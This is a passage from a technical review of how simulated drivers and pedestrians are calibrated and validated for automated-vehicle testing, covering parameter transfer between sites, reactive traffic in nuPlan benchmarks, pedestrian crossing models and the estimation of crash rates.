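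Punzo and colleagues would have preferred to test on held-out data, but most public trajectories are too short to divide, so they used the total sensitivity index, treating the recorded movement of the car ahead as one more factor. If that factor explains much of the variation in a model's error, the model's accuracy depends heavily on which recording is used. By this measure, the original Intelligent Driver Model was the most robust of five basic models, although it was among the least accurate. Their new version was the most accurate on 57 of the 109 trajectories and ranked second for robustness. In another family of models, three theories of how drivers adapt gave identical scores, which Punzo and colleagues think may be a symptom of overfitting.

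The index is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't replace a test on new drivers. Researchers who can't split a single trajectory into fitting and testing parts can still fit a population model to some drivers and test it on others.

### Moving a model to a new place

A developer who wants to test an AV in a new city may have no recordings from there and have to borrow parameter values from other sites. This is risky because fitted values differed widely between the three shared spaces. With one set of values for everyone at each site, the fitted strength of the force with which a car repels a pedestrian was 11.7 in Hamburg, 4.5 in Dalian and 1.5 in Ohio. Taken alone, these figures suggest that pedestrians are most wary of cars in Hamburg and least wary in Ohio.

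The push also depends on the range, which sets how quickly it fades with distance. The table shows the push from a car straight ahead, in the model's own units, when the gap between the model's circles around the pedestrian and the car is 0.25 metres or 1 metre.

| Site | Strength | Range | Push at 0.25 m | Push at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (HBS) | 11.7 | 0.91 m | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Dalian (DUT) | 4.5 | 0.27 m | 1.8 | 0.11 |
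| Ohio (CITR) | 1.5 | 0.69 m | 1.0 | 0.35 |

At one metre, the push is about three times as strong in Ohio as in Dalian, although Ohio's strength parameter is three times smaller. Below about half a metre, the push is stronger in Dalian. Comparing or averaging the strengths without the ranges therefore gives the wrong differences between the sites. The range also matters within Hamburg. One group there has a strength of 15.1, higher than the 11.7 for everyone together, but its range is only 0.1 metres, so a car one metre away has practically no effect on its members.

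Even the complete force differs by a factor of more than 30 between Hamburg and Dalian at one metre. Part of this difference is probably real, since people in Dalian did keep smaller distances. But the values also reflect every other difference between the sites. In Ohio, the vehicle was a golf cart and the pedestrians were taking part in an experiment. The Dalian scenes had about 20 pedestrians each, compared with two in Hamburg. A strong repulsive force would make a simulated crowd scatter, so the search may have lowered the force there.

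The decision rules changed as well. In Dalian, four of the game's weights came out as zero, including those for the other road user's speed and for whether the driver is already stopping for somebody. Drivers on that campus may ignore these factors, but it is just as likely that the search could not detect their influence from positions alone.

Johora and colleagues call their model general because the same structure works at all three sites once they refit the parameters, but they also had to adapt that structure. Cars can swerve away from pedestrians only in the Dalian version, and a rule for pedestrians who meet a car head-on or from behind applies only in the Ohio version. Someone has to watch recordings from a new site to decide which of these rules the model needs there.

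Prédhumeau and colleagues instead tested their fitted model, unchanged, at a new site, using 19 encounters staged in a car park in Nantes and recorded by the car's own sensors. They concluded that the model generalised well. This is better evidence of transfer than refitting, although the Nantes and Ohio experiments were both staged in campus car parks. Without local recordings, it would be sensible to test the AV with parameter sets from several sites and see whether the safety result changes.

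### Single vehicles and traffic flow together

Accurate models of individual drivers do not guarantee realistic traffic. If too few cars enter a simulated motorway, cut-ins on the AV will be too rare, however realistic each driver is. In *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, Hu, Li and colleagues (December 2025) describe a method that fits individual driver behaviour and overall traffic in turn.

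The first stage adjusts how many vehicles enter the road network at each entry point until the AV's average speed and the traffic density around it match the recording. Twelve entry flows with four possible values each give almost 17 million combinations. The team runs only 64 of them, selected with an orthogonal array, which is a list of test cases in which every pair of values for any two parameters occurs equally often. For example, three parameters with two values each need four cases instead of eight.

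The second stage adjusts vehicle behaviour to match the average headway of the surrounding vehicles, the distances at which the AV and the others change lanes, and the number of times another vehicle cuts in on the AV. Another 64 cases cover 20 behaviour parameters. For each parameter, the team averages the accuracy of all cases with the same value of that parameter, then takes the difference between the best and worst averages. The ten parameters with the largest differences go into a genetic algorithm that runs for up to 15 generations of 20 parameter sets. The algorithm mutates better sets less often, lowering the chance of mutation from 25% to as little as 5% for the best.

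The parameter selection is fast but crude. With so few cases, the effect of one parameter is mixed up with the joint effects of others. The total sensitivity index would separate them but require many more runs.

The data came from a 30-minute drive by one AV along 10 kilometres of expressway in Changchun, China. Compared with a method that fits only the traffic flow, the new method cut the total error in vehicle behaviour by 83.5% and took 77% less time. The paper's conclusion gives 96.9% for the same comparison of errors. Almost all of the improvement was in lane changes and cut-ins, and headways did not improve significantly.

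These figures should be treated with caution because Hu and colleagues describe no second drive for testing, and most of the measures they report are the ones the search optimised. The two flow measures it did not optimise, traffic volume and traffic speed, got slightly worse. The total error is also the sum of five percentages, one of which reaches 100% as soon as the simulated number of cut-ins is off by one, so a single cut-in can change the total a lot. The surrounding vehicles use a planning program designed for automated vehicles, with adjustable weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and matching the average headway does not make such a program react like a person.

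The two stages also interfere with each other. If the second stage makes drivers leave longer gaps, fewer cars fit on the road, and the traffic flow no longer matches as it did after the first stage. Hu and colleagues accept this as a trade-off. Alternating the two stages until neither changes much might reduce the conflict.

Punzo and colleagues found a similar conflict between ordinary driving and emergencies. The parameters that most affected how well a model fit ordinary trajectories also most affected whether its simulated drivers crashed. Since the recordings contain practically no crashes, parameter values that fit them perfectly may still fail in an emergency. They recommend treating calibration as a problem with two goals, which would produce a range of parameter sets, each of which can improve on one goal only by doing worse on the other. The researcher would then choose among them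 according to the purpose of the simulation.

### Fitting a range of people

Fitting one set of parameter values to all drivers can produce a simulated driver who resembles none of the real ones. If half of the drivers on a road keep a headway of 0.8 seconds and the other half 2.2 seconds, the calibration will settle near 1.5 seconds. At 20 m/s, with the Intelligent Driver Model's other parameters at their published values, the real gaps are about 19 and 49 metres, while the simulated gaps are all about 34 metres. An AV that needs 40 metres to change lane would never find a long enough gap in the simulation, although half of the real gaps are long enough.

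One way to represent differences between drivers is to fit each driver separately and simulate the whole collection. The fitted values will usually be too spread out, because they include the error in each fit. If real headways have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds and the random errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the fitted headways will have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 seconds. The simulation would then contain too many extremely cautious and extremely aggressive drivers. One solution is to estimate the average and the spread of the population directly, as Wang, Dogar and Markkula did for the people at the Leeds zebra crossing.

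The other error is to draw each parameter independently. If drivers who follow closely also tend to brake hard, independent draws will create drivers who follow closely but brake gently, and who will crash more often than anyone in the recordings. Punzo and colleagues avoid this with a Gaussian copula. They rank each fitted value among all the drivers, map the ranks onto a bell curve, and measure how strongly the resulting values are correlated between parameters. To create a new driver, they draw a set of correlated values and convert them back into a headway, a braking rate and so on. The new drivers keep the recorded spread of every parameter and the overall tendency for certain values to occur together.

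A copula reproduces whatever correlations the fitted values have, and some of them may not come from the drivers. When a larger minimum gap can compensate for a shorter headway in the fit, the search tends to pair large values of one with small values of the other, even if real drivers show no such pattern. Fixing one of the two before the fit removes the false correlation. Recordings of the same driver at several speeds are better because they let the researcher measure both.

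## Testing how simulated road users react to an automated vehicle

Calibration makes simulated road users resemble people in recorded situations, but an AV under test creates new ones. If it brakes for a plastic bag or pulls out where the recorded driver waited, there is no record of what the people around it would have done from then on.

### The missing recording

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that a real drive shows only the outcome of the action the AV took, so it can't be used to test a prediction about a different action. The paper instead runs the same scene several times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, changing only what the AV does and whether another car gets in its way. This gives the exact outcome of each action, but only for CARLA's cars, which repeat the same movements whatever the AV does.

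A high score on recordings doesn't show how a model will react to an AV, because models that fit the recordings equally well can react differently. Suppose that in every recording the car ahead slows down only before junctions. One simulated driver slows because the car ahead does, and another because a junction is near. They brake in the same places and equally hard, so every measure of position, speed or distance gives them the same score. Then, in simulation, the AV ahead stops halfway down a street for a cyclist. The first driver stops too, but the second runs into the AV. Only a recording of a car stopping away from a junction could have distinguished the two models. Rahmani and colleagues list validity under this kind of intervention among the questions that earlier surveys leave open.

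The Waymo challenge has the same limitation, because the entrants' own models control the AV too. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *ReactSim-Bench* that a simulator controlling every vehicle can coordinate them all to avoid conflicts. It can't do that once a developer connects real AV software.

One test takes the AV's movements from outside the simulator. It uses nuPlan scenes with other vehicles close by, for which AV software proposed new paths. Paths that were too close to the recording, left the road or were physically impossible were discarded, and the rest were checked by hand. In the 2,636 scenes that remain, the AV departs from the recording by heading in a different direction (799 scenes), shifting sideways (900) or changing speed (937). When the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements, the AV collides with at least one of them in 83% of the scenes, so the simulated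 drivers have to react. The test counts the collisions they cause, very short times to collision, departures from the road, wrong-way driving and impossible manoeuvres.

Checking that simulated reactions are safe and legal is a useful minimum requirement, since a model that fails is no good for testing an AV. But human reactions are not always safe or legal. A simulated driver who gives way to everybody would do very well on this check, and an AV tested among such drivers would find every gap open. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates videos of traffic, also uses human raters to compare the reactions in different systems' videos. Raters can spot a car that ignores an obvious collision, but they can't tell from a video whether 60% or 90% of drivers would have given way.

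### The same planners in different traffic

Researchers can measure how much the model of road users' reactions matters by testing the same automated vehicle (AV) software in several kinds of simulated traffic. Two teams did this in 2025 for the planner, the part of the software that decides the AV's path and speed. Both used nuPlan, which scores each run from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safety margins, and gives zero if the AV causes a collision or leaves the road.

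nuPlan's standard reacting cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they ignore an AV that is trying to merge, then brake too hard when it moves in. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with a neural network trained on recordings. The change reversed the order of two well-known planners on nuPlan's hard test set. PDM-Closed, which tries out several paths along its lane and picks one by written rules, fell from 75.2 to 67.3. Diffusion-Planner, a network that imitates human drivers, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, by 90.6 to 88.5.

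*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of change with the SMART network, testing 13 planners and the replayed human driver. Nearly all scores fell, as PDM-Closed's did in nuPlan-R, but the two planners kept their relative order.

| Planner on the hard test set | Rule-based traffic (Peng and colleagues) | Learned traffic (Peng and colleagues) | Rule-based traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Learned traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) |
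|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and network) | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
| Diffusion-Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |
| Human driver, replayed | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |

With rule-based traffic, the two teams' scores differ by at most about 1.3 points, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the learned traffic. Both kinds of learned traffic match the recordings far more closely than the rule-based cars do. SMART's cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions over 8 seconds, against 9.6 metres for the rule-based cars. In nuPlan-R, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for time to collision (TTC) was 0.015 with learned traffic, against 0.062 with rule-based traffic. Even so, the two learned models lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of planners.

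The last row of the table suggests a reason for the reversal. A replayed human driver can't react to anything, so it scores well only if the traffic around it does roughly what it did in the recording. Its score rose by 17 points in nuPlan-R's learned traffic and fell by 5 in SMART's, so nuPlan-R's traffic probably stays closer to the recorded scene. This is partly by design. nuPlan-R uses distance, relative speed and heading to pick the vehicles that interact most with the AV. Only those vehicles react, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. Such traffic suits planners that imitate the recorded driver. On nuPlan's standard scenes, Diffusion-Planner scores 90 in log replay and 83 among rule-based cars, while PDM-Closed scores 93 in both. Part of the reversal may therefore come from traffic that resembles log replay, though neither team tested this explanation.

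The hard test set is also biased against PDM-Closed in both studies because, for each scene type, it contains the 20 of 100 scenes on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. A planner with different weaknesses will look better on it than on a fresh set of equally difficult scenes.

The drops in Hagedorn and colleagues' results varied by planner type and test set. On the standard set, planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average and the two rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard set, the imitation-trained planners lost 2.8 and the rule-based planners 4.5. Some scores in lane changes and turns rose by up to 12 points because SMART's cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The best planner overall, CaRL, had learned by trial and error among rule-based cars. When it had to change lanes in dense traffic, it scored 66 among such cars and 29 among SMART's. This result comes from only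 ten scenes, so a single failure can change a score by up to ten points, but the drop is consistent with CaRL having learned to exploit traffic that accommodated it.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that four driving systems ranked in the same order under log replay and among reacting cars. But when they replaced the reacting traffic with a few IDM cars, about half of the runs ended differently and the scores rose. This replacement changed the number of cars as well as their behaviour, so it gives only an upper limit on the effect of behaviour.

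A developer can guard against this by reporting a planner's results in several kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replayed, rule-based and SMART cars. If the conclusion about the planner is the same in all three, the reaction model probably has little effect on it. If the conclusion changes, more runs in any one simulator won't resolve the disagreement.

### Scores that depend on the recording

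Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that part of the shift in both nuPlan studies comes from the scoring. Some rules measure how far the AV strays from the recorded driver's path, which becomes harder to follow as traffic becomes more reactive.

Such a rule can penalize good driving. For example, the recorded driver may have used the left lane of an empty road with two lanes in the same direction. An AV that drives in the right lane at the same speed is just as safe, but it loses points for being 3.5 metres away from the recorded position. A replay of the recorded driver scores 100% on these rules by definition.

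The team measured the effect on 150 Waymo scenes with its own planner and 25 rules. On the two rules that limited the AV's deviation from the recorded path, to 2.4 and 4 metres, the planner scored 10.1 points below the replayed human. On the 16 safety and traffic rules, it scored 0.04 points below, although it did worse on some of them, such as staying on the drivable surface. The planner lost to the human in 44 scenes and won in 32 when all 25 rules were counted, but lost in 30 and won in 34 when only the safety and traffic rules were counted.

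That is good evidence about the effect of such rules, but it doesn't explain the nuPlan results. Both 2025 studies used nuPlan's closed-loop score, which contains no rule of this kind according to Hajieghrary and colleagues' own audit. They also ran their experiment only among rule-based cars, so they never observed the penalty growing as traffic became more realistic. The objection does apply to any benchmark that includes resemblance to the recording in its total score. Such a benchmark could report resemblance separately from its other measures without computing anything new.

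### Pedestrians who judge the gap

The choice of pedestrian model can change an AV's test results even more. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) compared CARLA's default pedestrian with COMMOTIONS, a model of how people see an approaching car, decide whether to cross and start walking. The default pedestrian heads for its destination and makes simple movements to avoid anyone nearby, without predicting where the car will be or deciding whether to cross.

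In the test, an AV approached a zebra crossing without signals at 30 km/h. The pedestrian started 2 metres from the kerb when the AV was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The team used two AV control systems, CARLA's own and Autoware, an open-source driving stack, and ran every combination 20 times. For COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs consisted of four attempts by each of five simulated people.

| Measure | Default CARLA pedestrian | COMMOTIONS pedestrian |
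|---|---|---|
| Collisions | several, mostly at 10 to 14 seconds | none |
| Pedestrian crosses before the AV | no clear trend; often even at 6 seconds with CARLA's AV | from about 10% at 6 seconds to nearly 100% at 18 |
| AV brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² | over 80% of runs at 6 seconds with CARLA's AV | under 20% at every distance; almost never with Autoware |

The accepted gaps are the best evidence that COMMOTIONS is more realistic, because real pedestrians also cross more often when they have more time. Its lack of collisions is weaker evidence, since a pedestrian who never crossed would have none either. Still, the default pedestrian's collisions are strange, because somebody who sets off at once at a normal pace clears the AV's lane in about five seconds, well before a car 10 seconds away arrives. The two pedestrians also started from slightly different places, because CARLA can put its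 own pedestrian only at fixed points on the map. Wang and colleagues did not compare either model with recordings from a matching crossing.

An unrealistic simulated pedestrian can also lead a developer to build a worse AV. Wang and colleagues used different simulated pedestrians to tune the distance at which CARLA's AV starts an emergency stop. They then tested each version of the AV against the same 100 COMMOTIONS encounters, each timed to be as close a call as possible for the simulated pedestrian.

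| Pedestrians used for tuning | Average post-encroachment time (PET) | Lowest PET | Runs with braking above 2.5 m/s² | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| COMMOTIONS, riskiest encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| COMMOTIONS, random encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| A deliberately reckless jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

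Tuning against the jaywalker produced an AV that braked too early and lost the most time. But the comparison favours the AVs tuned on COMMOTIONS, because COMMOTIONS also supplied the test encounters, including the riskiest ones. If some real pedestrians behave like the jaywalker, the extra caution may be worth losing a quarter of a second.

### Real encounters that ended differently

Recordings don't show how the same people would have reacted to a different car, but a researcher can look for different people in nearly the same situation. For example, the AV in a simulation might slow down for a pedestrian when the recorded driver didn't. A large dataset probably includes another driver who, at the same distance and speed, did slow down for a pedestrian at the same kerb. The second pedestrian's behaviour is an estimate of how the first would have reacted if the car had slowed down.

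Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each and found 562 encounters between a car and one pedestrian or a couple. When the car was the same number of seconds away, some pedestrians went first and others waited. A simulated pedestrian should go first in the same proportion of encounters at each time gap.

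Matching runs out of data quickly. Sorting the 562 encounters by five time gaps and two crossings leaves about 56 per group. Sorting them further by three bands of car speed, three bands of walking speed and two age groups leaves about three per group, too few to estimate a proportion. Groups that are too broad leave other differences uncontrolled. For example, drivers may slow down because a pedestrian is already striding towards the kerb, and that pedestrian would have been more likely to go first anyway. A model that copies this pattern will exaggerate the effect of slowing down. Kalantari and colleagues make the general point that street recordings show correlations without establishing causes.

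Matching also fails in the situations where simulation is most needed. If an AV stops in the middle of an empty street because its software mistook a shadow for a person, the dataset may not include a human driver who did the same.

### People in linked simulators

An experiment can create encounters that street recordings lack. In the study that Kalantari and colleagues set out to validate, 32 pairs of volunteers met in a shared virtual street. One person sat in a moving driving simulator while the other walked in a room with a projected road. Each pair met 40 times, with the car between 2 and 7 seconds away and with or without a zebra crossing. Because the researchers control how the car approaches and each person faces several versions of the situation, they can separate the effect of timing from differences between pedestrians.

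The team used recordings from Leeds to check whether people behave in the simulator as they do on the street. The researchers distinguish relative validity, where a change has the same kind of effect in both places, from absolute validity, where the measured values match. Relative validity was good. At staggered crossings, where pedestrians cross one lane at a time, the share who went first rose with the time gap in a similar way in both places, with a correlation of 0.94. But a correlation over a handful of time gaps mostly shows that both shares rise together, and at 5 seconds the two differed significantly. The team also fitted five models of who goes first to each dataset, and the models ranked similarly on both.

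The measured values differed between the simulator and the street. Drivers who let a pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.49 seconds in the simulator and 2.56 on the street. Pedestrians walked more slowly in the simulator, which Kalantari and colleagues attribute to a weaker sense of risk. Other differences come from the study's design. Volunteers were told to act as if they were late for a meeting, drivers saw the pedestrian as a set of pink spheres, and all the pedestrians were between 19 and 34. Older people walked more slowly on the street, an effect the simulator study could not detect.

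Simulator experiments with volunteers can show whether a simulated pedestrian's behaviour changes in the right direction when the car slows, speeds up or stops in an odd place. They are a poor source for exact delays and walking speeds, which should be measured on the street. The same caution applies to COMMOTIONS, since its developers checked it against the outcomes of a linked-simulator study. A next step is to replace the human driver with AV software so that volunteers react to the system under test, although they would still know that the car can't hurt them.

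### Recordings of people near real AVs

The most direct substitute is to record how people behave around AVs already on the road. Most models discussed in this section were not trained on such data. The 1,300 hours of driving in nuPlan come from expert human drivers, so a network trained on them learns how people respond to human drivers. If people treat driverless cars differently, for instance because they expect them always to stop, more data of this kind won't show it.

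There is little evidence so far. The Phoenix recordings, for example, include only ten human drivers who set off behind a robotaxi at a signal. Comparing pedestrians' responses to AVs and to human drivers in Argoverse 2 is also difficult because the samples are small and the situations differ.

These recordings also reflect one version of the AV's software. If last year's AV kept a three-second gap behind every car, the data show how people merge in front of an AV that keeps that gap. If an update cuts the gap to two seconds, there are again no recordings of how people react to the AV's current behavior. People's habits may change too as they get used to the cars.

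Updates to an automated vehicle's software offer a fair test of simulated road users. A company with a fleet can calibrate the simulated road users on recordings made before an update, run the new software among them, and write down the predicted share of drivers who cut in and pedestrians who go first. It can then release the update carefully on a few streets and compare the predictions with what people did. The predictions have to come first, because adjusting the model afterwards to fit the new recordings only shows that it can match behaviour already recorded. This method only works for changes safe enough to release, so it can't test reactions to dangerous driving, for which linked simulators remain the better source.

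## Checking the rate of near-misses and crashes

A simulated driver can follow, merge and give way like a real driver and still crash hundreds of times as often. The crash rate depends on events so rare that the recordings used to build the model may not contain any.

### Why ordinary driving reveals little about crashes

Suppose real drivers crash once per million kilometres. A simulated driver who travels at 10 m/s and chooses a new movement every 0.4 seconds makes 250 million choices over that distance. If one choice in a million causes a crash, the simulated driver crashes 250 times for every real crash. The other 999,999 in every million are fine, so average errors in position, speed and distance barely change.

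More recordings of the same kind don't help much. The vehicles in highD drove roughly 46,000 km in total, over which we would expect 0.05 crashes at a rate of about one per million km. A network trained on these recordings has no crashes to learn from, so its crash rate depends on how its small errors add up.

The traffic generator in *RADE* (2025) has a setting for how risky the traffic should be. As the researchers raised it, the share of simulated episodes with a crash rose from 20.6% to 50.6%, but they still judged the driving statistically realistic, including how drivers yielded at a roundabout. Someone who checked only the ordinary driving would have no basis for choosing between those settings.

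### The arithmetic of a crash rate

If crashes happen independently, a count of N crashes has a standard deviation of about √N. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the rate, is therefore 1.96/√N. To know the rate to within 20%,

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

Kalra and Paddock needed the same number of deaths, 96, to estimate a death rate. At one crash per million kilometres, observing 96 crashes takes 96 million km of driving, or about 219 years at 50 km/h. Every vehicle in a traffic simulation can be counted, so a thousand simulated cars running at once would cover the distance in 80 simulated days. However, only the AV's own kilometres count towards its crash rate.

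The number of crashes needed rises quickly with the precision required. Estimating the crash rate to within 10% takes 384 crashes. If a particular type makes up 5% of all crashes, estimating its rate to within 20% takes 1,920 crashes in total.

Validation compares the real rate with the simulated rate, and both are uncertain. With 96 real crashes and 96 simulated ones, the ratio between the rates has a margin of error of about 28%. With only ten real crashes, the margin is over 60%, however many crashes are simulated.

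The crashes also have to occur in natural proportions. *TeraSim* (2025) defines the crash rate as the number of crashes divided by the distance the AV travels, and points out that it can't be measured from a set of scenarios chosen in advance. If an AV crashes in 3 of 100 chosen cut-ins, that result can't be converted to crashes per mile without knowing how often such cut-ins happen.

### NeuralNDE: letting some crashes happen

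The best-known attempt to reproduce rare events accurately is *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Michigan. It simulates a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors record every vehicle there 2.5 times a second, and the data include real crashes.

The NeuralNDE simulator moves in steps of 0.4 seconds. At each step, a neural network takes the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles and predicts a range of next positions for each one. The simulator then draws one position per vehicle from these ranges. On its own, the network produces far too many crashes, because nearly all its training data show normal driving.

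A second component, the conflict critic, therefore checks whether any two vehicles would overlap in the new positions. If they would, it allows the crash with a certain probability. If it doesn't allow the crash, a further network, the safety mapper, shifts the vehicles to the nearest positions that avoid it. The safety mapper learned to do this from a rule in which two vehicles about to collide push each other apart along their directions of travel. Yan and colleagues report that it cuts the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

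The probability of letting a crash happen is the adjustable part. They start with one value p for every type of crash, run the simulation, measure its crash rate c, and correct p in proportion to the real rate:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p\cdot\frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c}$$

They repeat this until the rates agree, then adjust the probability for each crash type j in the same way:

$$p_j = p\cdot\frac{\text{real share of type } j}{\text{simulated share of type } j}$$

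Suppose the critic accepts 1% of predicted crashes, and the simulation then produces 2 crashes per 10,000 km where the real rate is 1.2. The next acceptance rate to try is 0.6%. If 60% of the simulated crashes are then rear-end collisions, compared with 30% of the real ones, the critic should accept only 0.3% of predicted rear-end collisions.

Yan and colleagues ran about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic on 1,000 processor cores. The simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Both rates are about 200 times the average they cite for human drivers, one crash per million miles, because every kilometre at the roundabout is driven in conflict with other traffic. Checking the crash rate there takes much less simulation, since 96 crashes occur in only about 800,000 km.

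The agreement in crash rate is weak evidence of realism because the researchers adjusted the simulation until its rate matched the real one. The same is true of the mix of crash types. The agreement is also closer than the real data can support. Knowing a rate to within 3% requires more than 4,000 crashes, which would be over two a day for the five years of police reports that supplied the real crash types.

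Yan and colleagues' results for crash severity and near-misses are more informative. They did not fit severity, which they estimated from each vehicle's change in speed on impact, but it was close to the severity in police reports. They also found a close match for near-misses, measured by the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart and by post-encroachment time (PET). They did not tune the critic's probabilities to either near-miss measure, although the network had learned from the same roundabout.

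The checks do not include acceleration, so they don't test whether a real car could make the corrections that the safety mapper uses to prevent crashes. At 30 km/h a car covers 3.3 metres in one 0.4-second step, and emergency braking at 8 m/s² shortens that by only about 0.6 metres. If the safety mapper has to move a car back by 2 metres to prevent a crash, no real driver could have braked hard enough to do the same. Some of the simulated near-misses may therefore be physically impossible.

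A stronger test would use the fitted probabilities, unchanged, to predict crashes outside the data they were fitted to, such as those in the following years or at another roundabout. Yan and colleagues simulated a German roundabout, but compared only normal driving there. They also acknowledge that people may drive differently around an AV, in which case probabilities fitted to crashes between human drivers may not carry over.

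### Building crashes out of human errors

In the 2025 version of the Michigan AV assessment, Liu and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model, calibrated on Waymo's recordings and an American study of 100 instrumented cars. That model is accident-free by design, so every simulated crash results from an error that the researchers added. They set the probabilities of these errors so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched Michigan's crash records from 2016 to 2021.

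In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues describe the errors in more detail. They start from a study that attributes 41% of crashes to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleepiness. At every step of the simulation, each vehicle has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. Dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and failures to yield then arise without being scripted.

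To calibrate the errors, they count the simulated crashes of each type that each kind of error causes, then scale the error probabilities to bring the totals as close as possible to the real ones. If the simulation produces 6 rear-end crashes per million km, all caused by overlooking the car ahead, and the real figure is 9, the probability of that error should rise by half. This assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, which holds only for small changes. They therefore limit each scaling factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation, and repeat.

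Making simulated drivers sometimes overlook a neighbour is easier to inspect than NeuralNDE's acceptance probabilities, since a reader can ask whether real drivers do so that often. But it treats a bad decision as a failure to see. A driver who misjudges a gap usually brakes late, while one who has overlooked the other car does not brake at all and probably hits it faster. The simulation could therefore have the right number of crashes and still make them too severe.

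Realistic crash rates make testing slow, so Liu and colleagues raise the frequency of dangerous behaviour and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If x is a test episode, P its probability in realistic traffic and q its probability in the more dangerous test traffic, then

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]$$

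Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one in 10,000 realistic episodes, and the AV crashes in 20% of them. Seeing 100 crashes would take 5 million episodes. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in one in 10 episodes, 5,000 episodes are enough, and each crash is then weighted by 1/1,000.

Liu and colleagues call the result unbiased, which is correct for the simulated traffic. But if real drivers make that cut-in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate is half the true rate, and running more episodes will make it more precise without correcting the error.

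### Models trained on crashes

Researchers can also model dangerous behaviour using records of human crashes. Lu and colleagues train one network on ordinary driving and another only on risky situations, described by the relative position, heading and speed of two vehicles. The second network compresses these situations into a small space in which similar dangers lie close together. When the simulation detects a risk factor, an optimiser adjusts the ordinary driving network until the next positions fall in a chosen part of that space. This shifts the simulated driver from normal driving to a particular kind of danger, and the episode ends if there is a collision.

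Reusing a network trained on ordinary driving makes good use of scarce data on dangerous events, because the network already models how cars move. But the rule that switches between the ordinary and dangerous modes determines how often danger arises, so the method suits stress tests better than crash-rate estimates.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in its generated scenarios with the mix in real crash records and finds a close match. As with NeuralNDE, the match partly results from the design, since the generator receives the real mix as an input. The paper argues that the generator nonetheless identifies dangers mainly from the scene. Repeating the comparison without giving the generator the real mix would show how much of the match comes from the scene.

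### Two "competent and careful" drivers in real near-crashes

Fitting a simulator to the crash rate doesn't show that its simulated drivers respond to danger as people would. Recordings of near-crashes can test this directly. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used them to test two driver models from UN Regulation 157 in sudden cut-ins. The regulation covers automated lane keeping and uses the models as a benchmark for the crashes that a "competent and careful" human could prevent.

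The first model, the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), uses fixed thresholds. It detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s² if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s².

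The near-crashes come from SHRP2, an American project that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Its database held 685 suitable events, only three of which were crashes. Of the first 209 near-crashes with usable data, 38 remained after review. The others had poor video, slow traffic, a distracted driver, or a driver who swerved instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video.

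They then removed the human driver's response. The simulated car kept its speed from the moment the driver began to brake in the recording until one of the models took over, while the other car repeated its recorded path. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| Driver | Crashes in those 24 events | Start of braking, compared with the human (median) | Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane |
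|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0 | – | 63% |
| CCDM | 3 | 0.5 s later | 35% |
| FSM | 0 | 0.7 s earlier | 71% |

The CCDM's three crashes all involved a car that moved sideways quickly, because the model's reaction delay is fixed. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide that drifts over at 0.5 m/s is about 0.1 metres across the line when the CCDM starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s it is 1.25 metres across. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the CCDM cannot.

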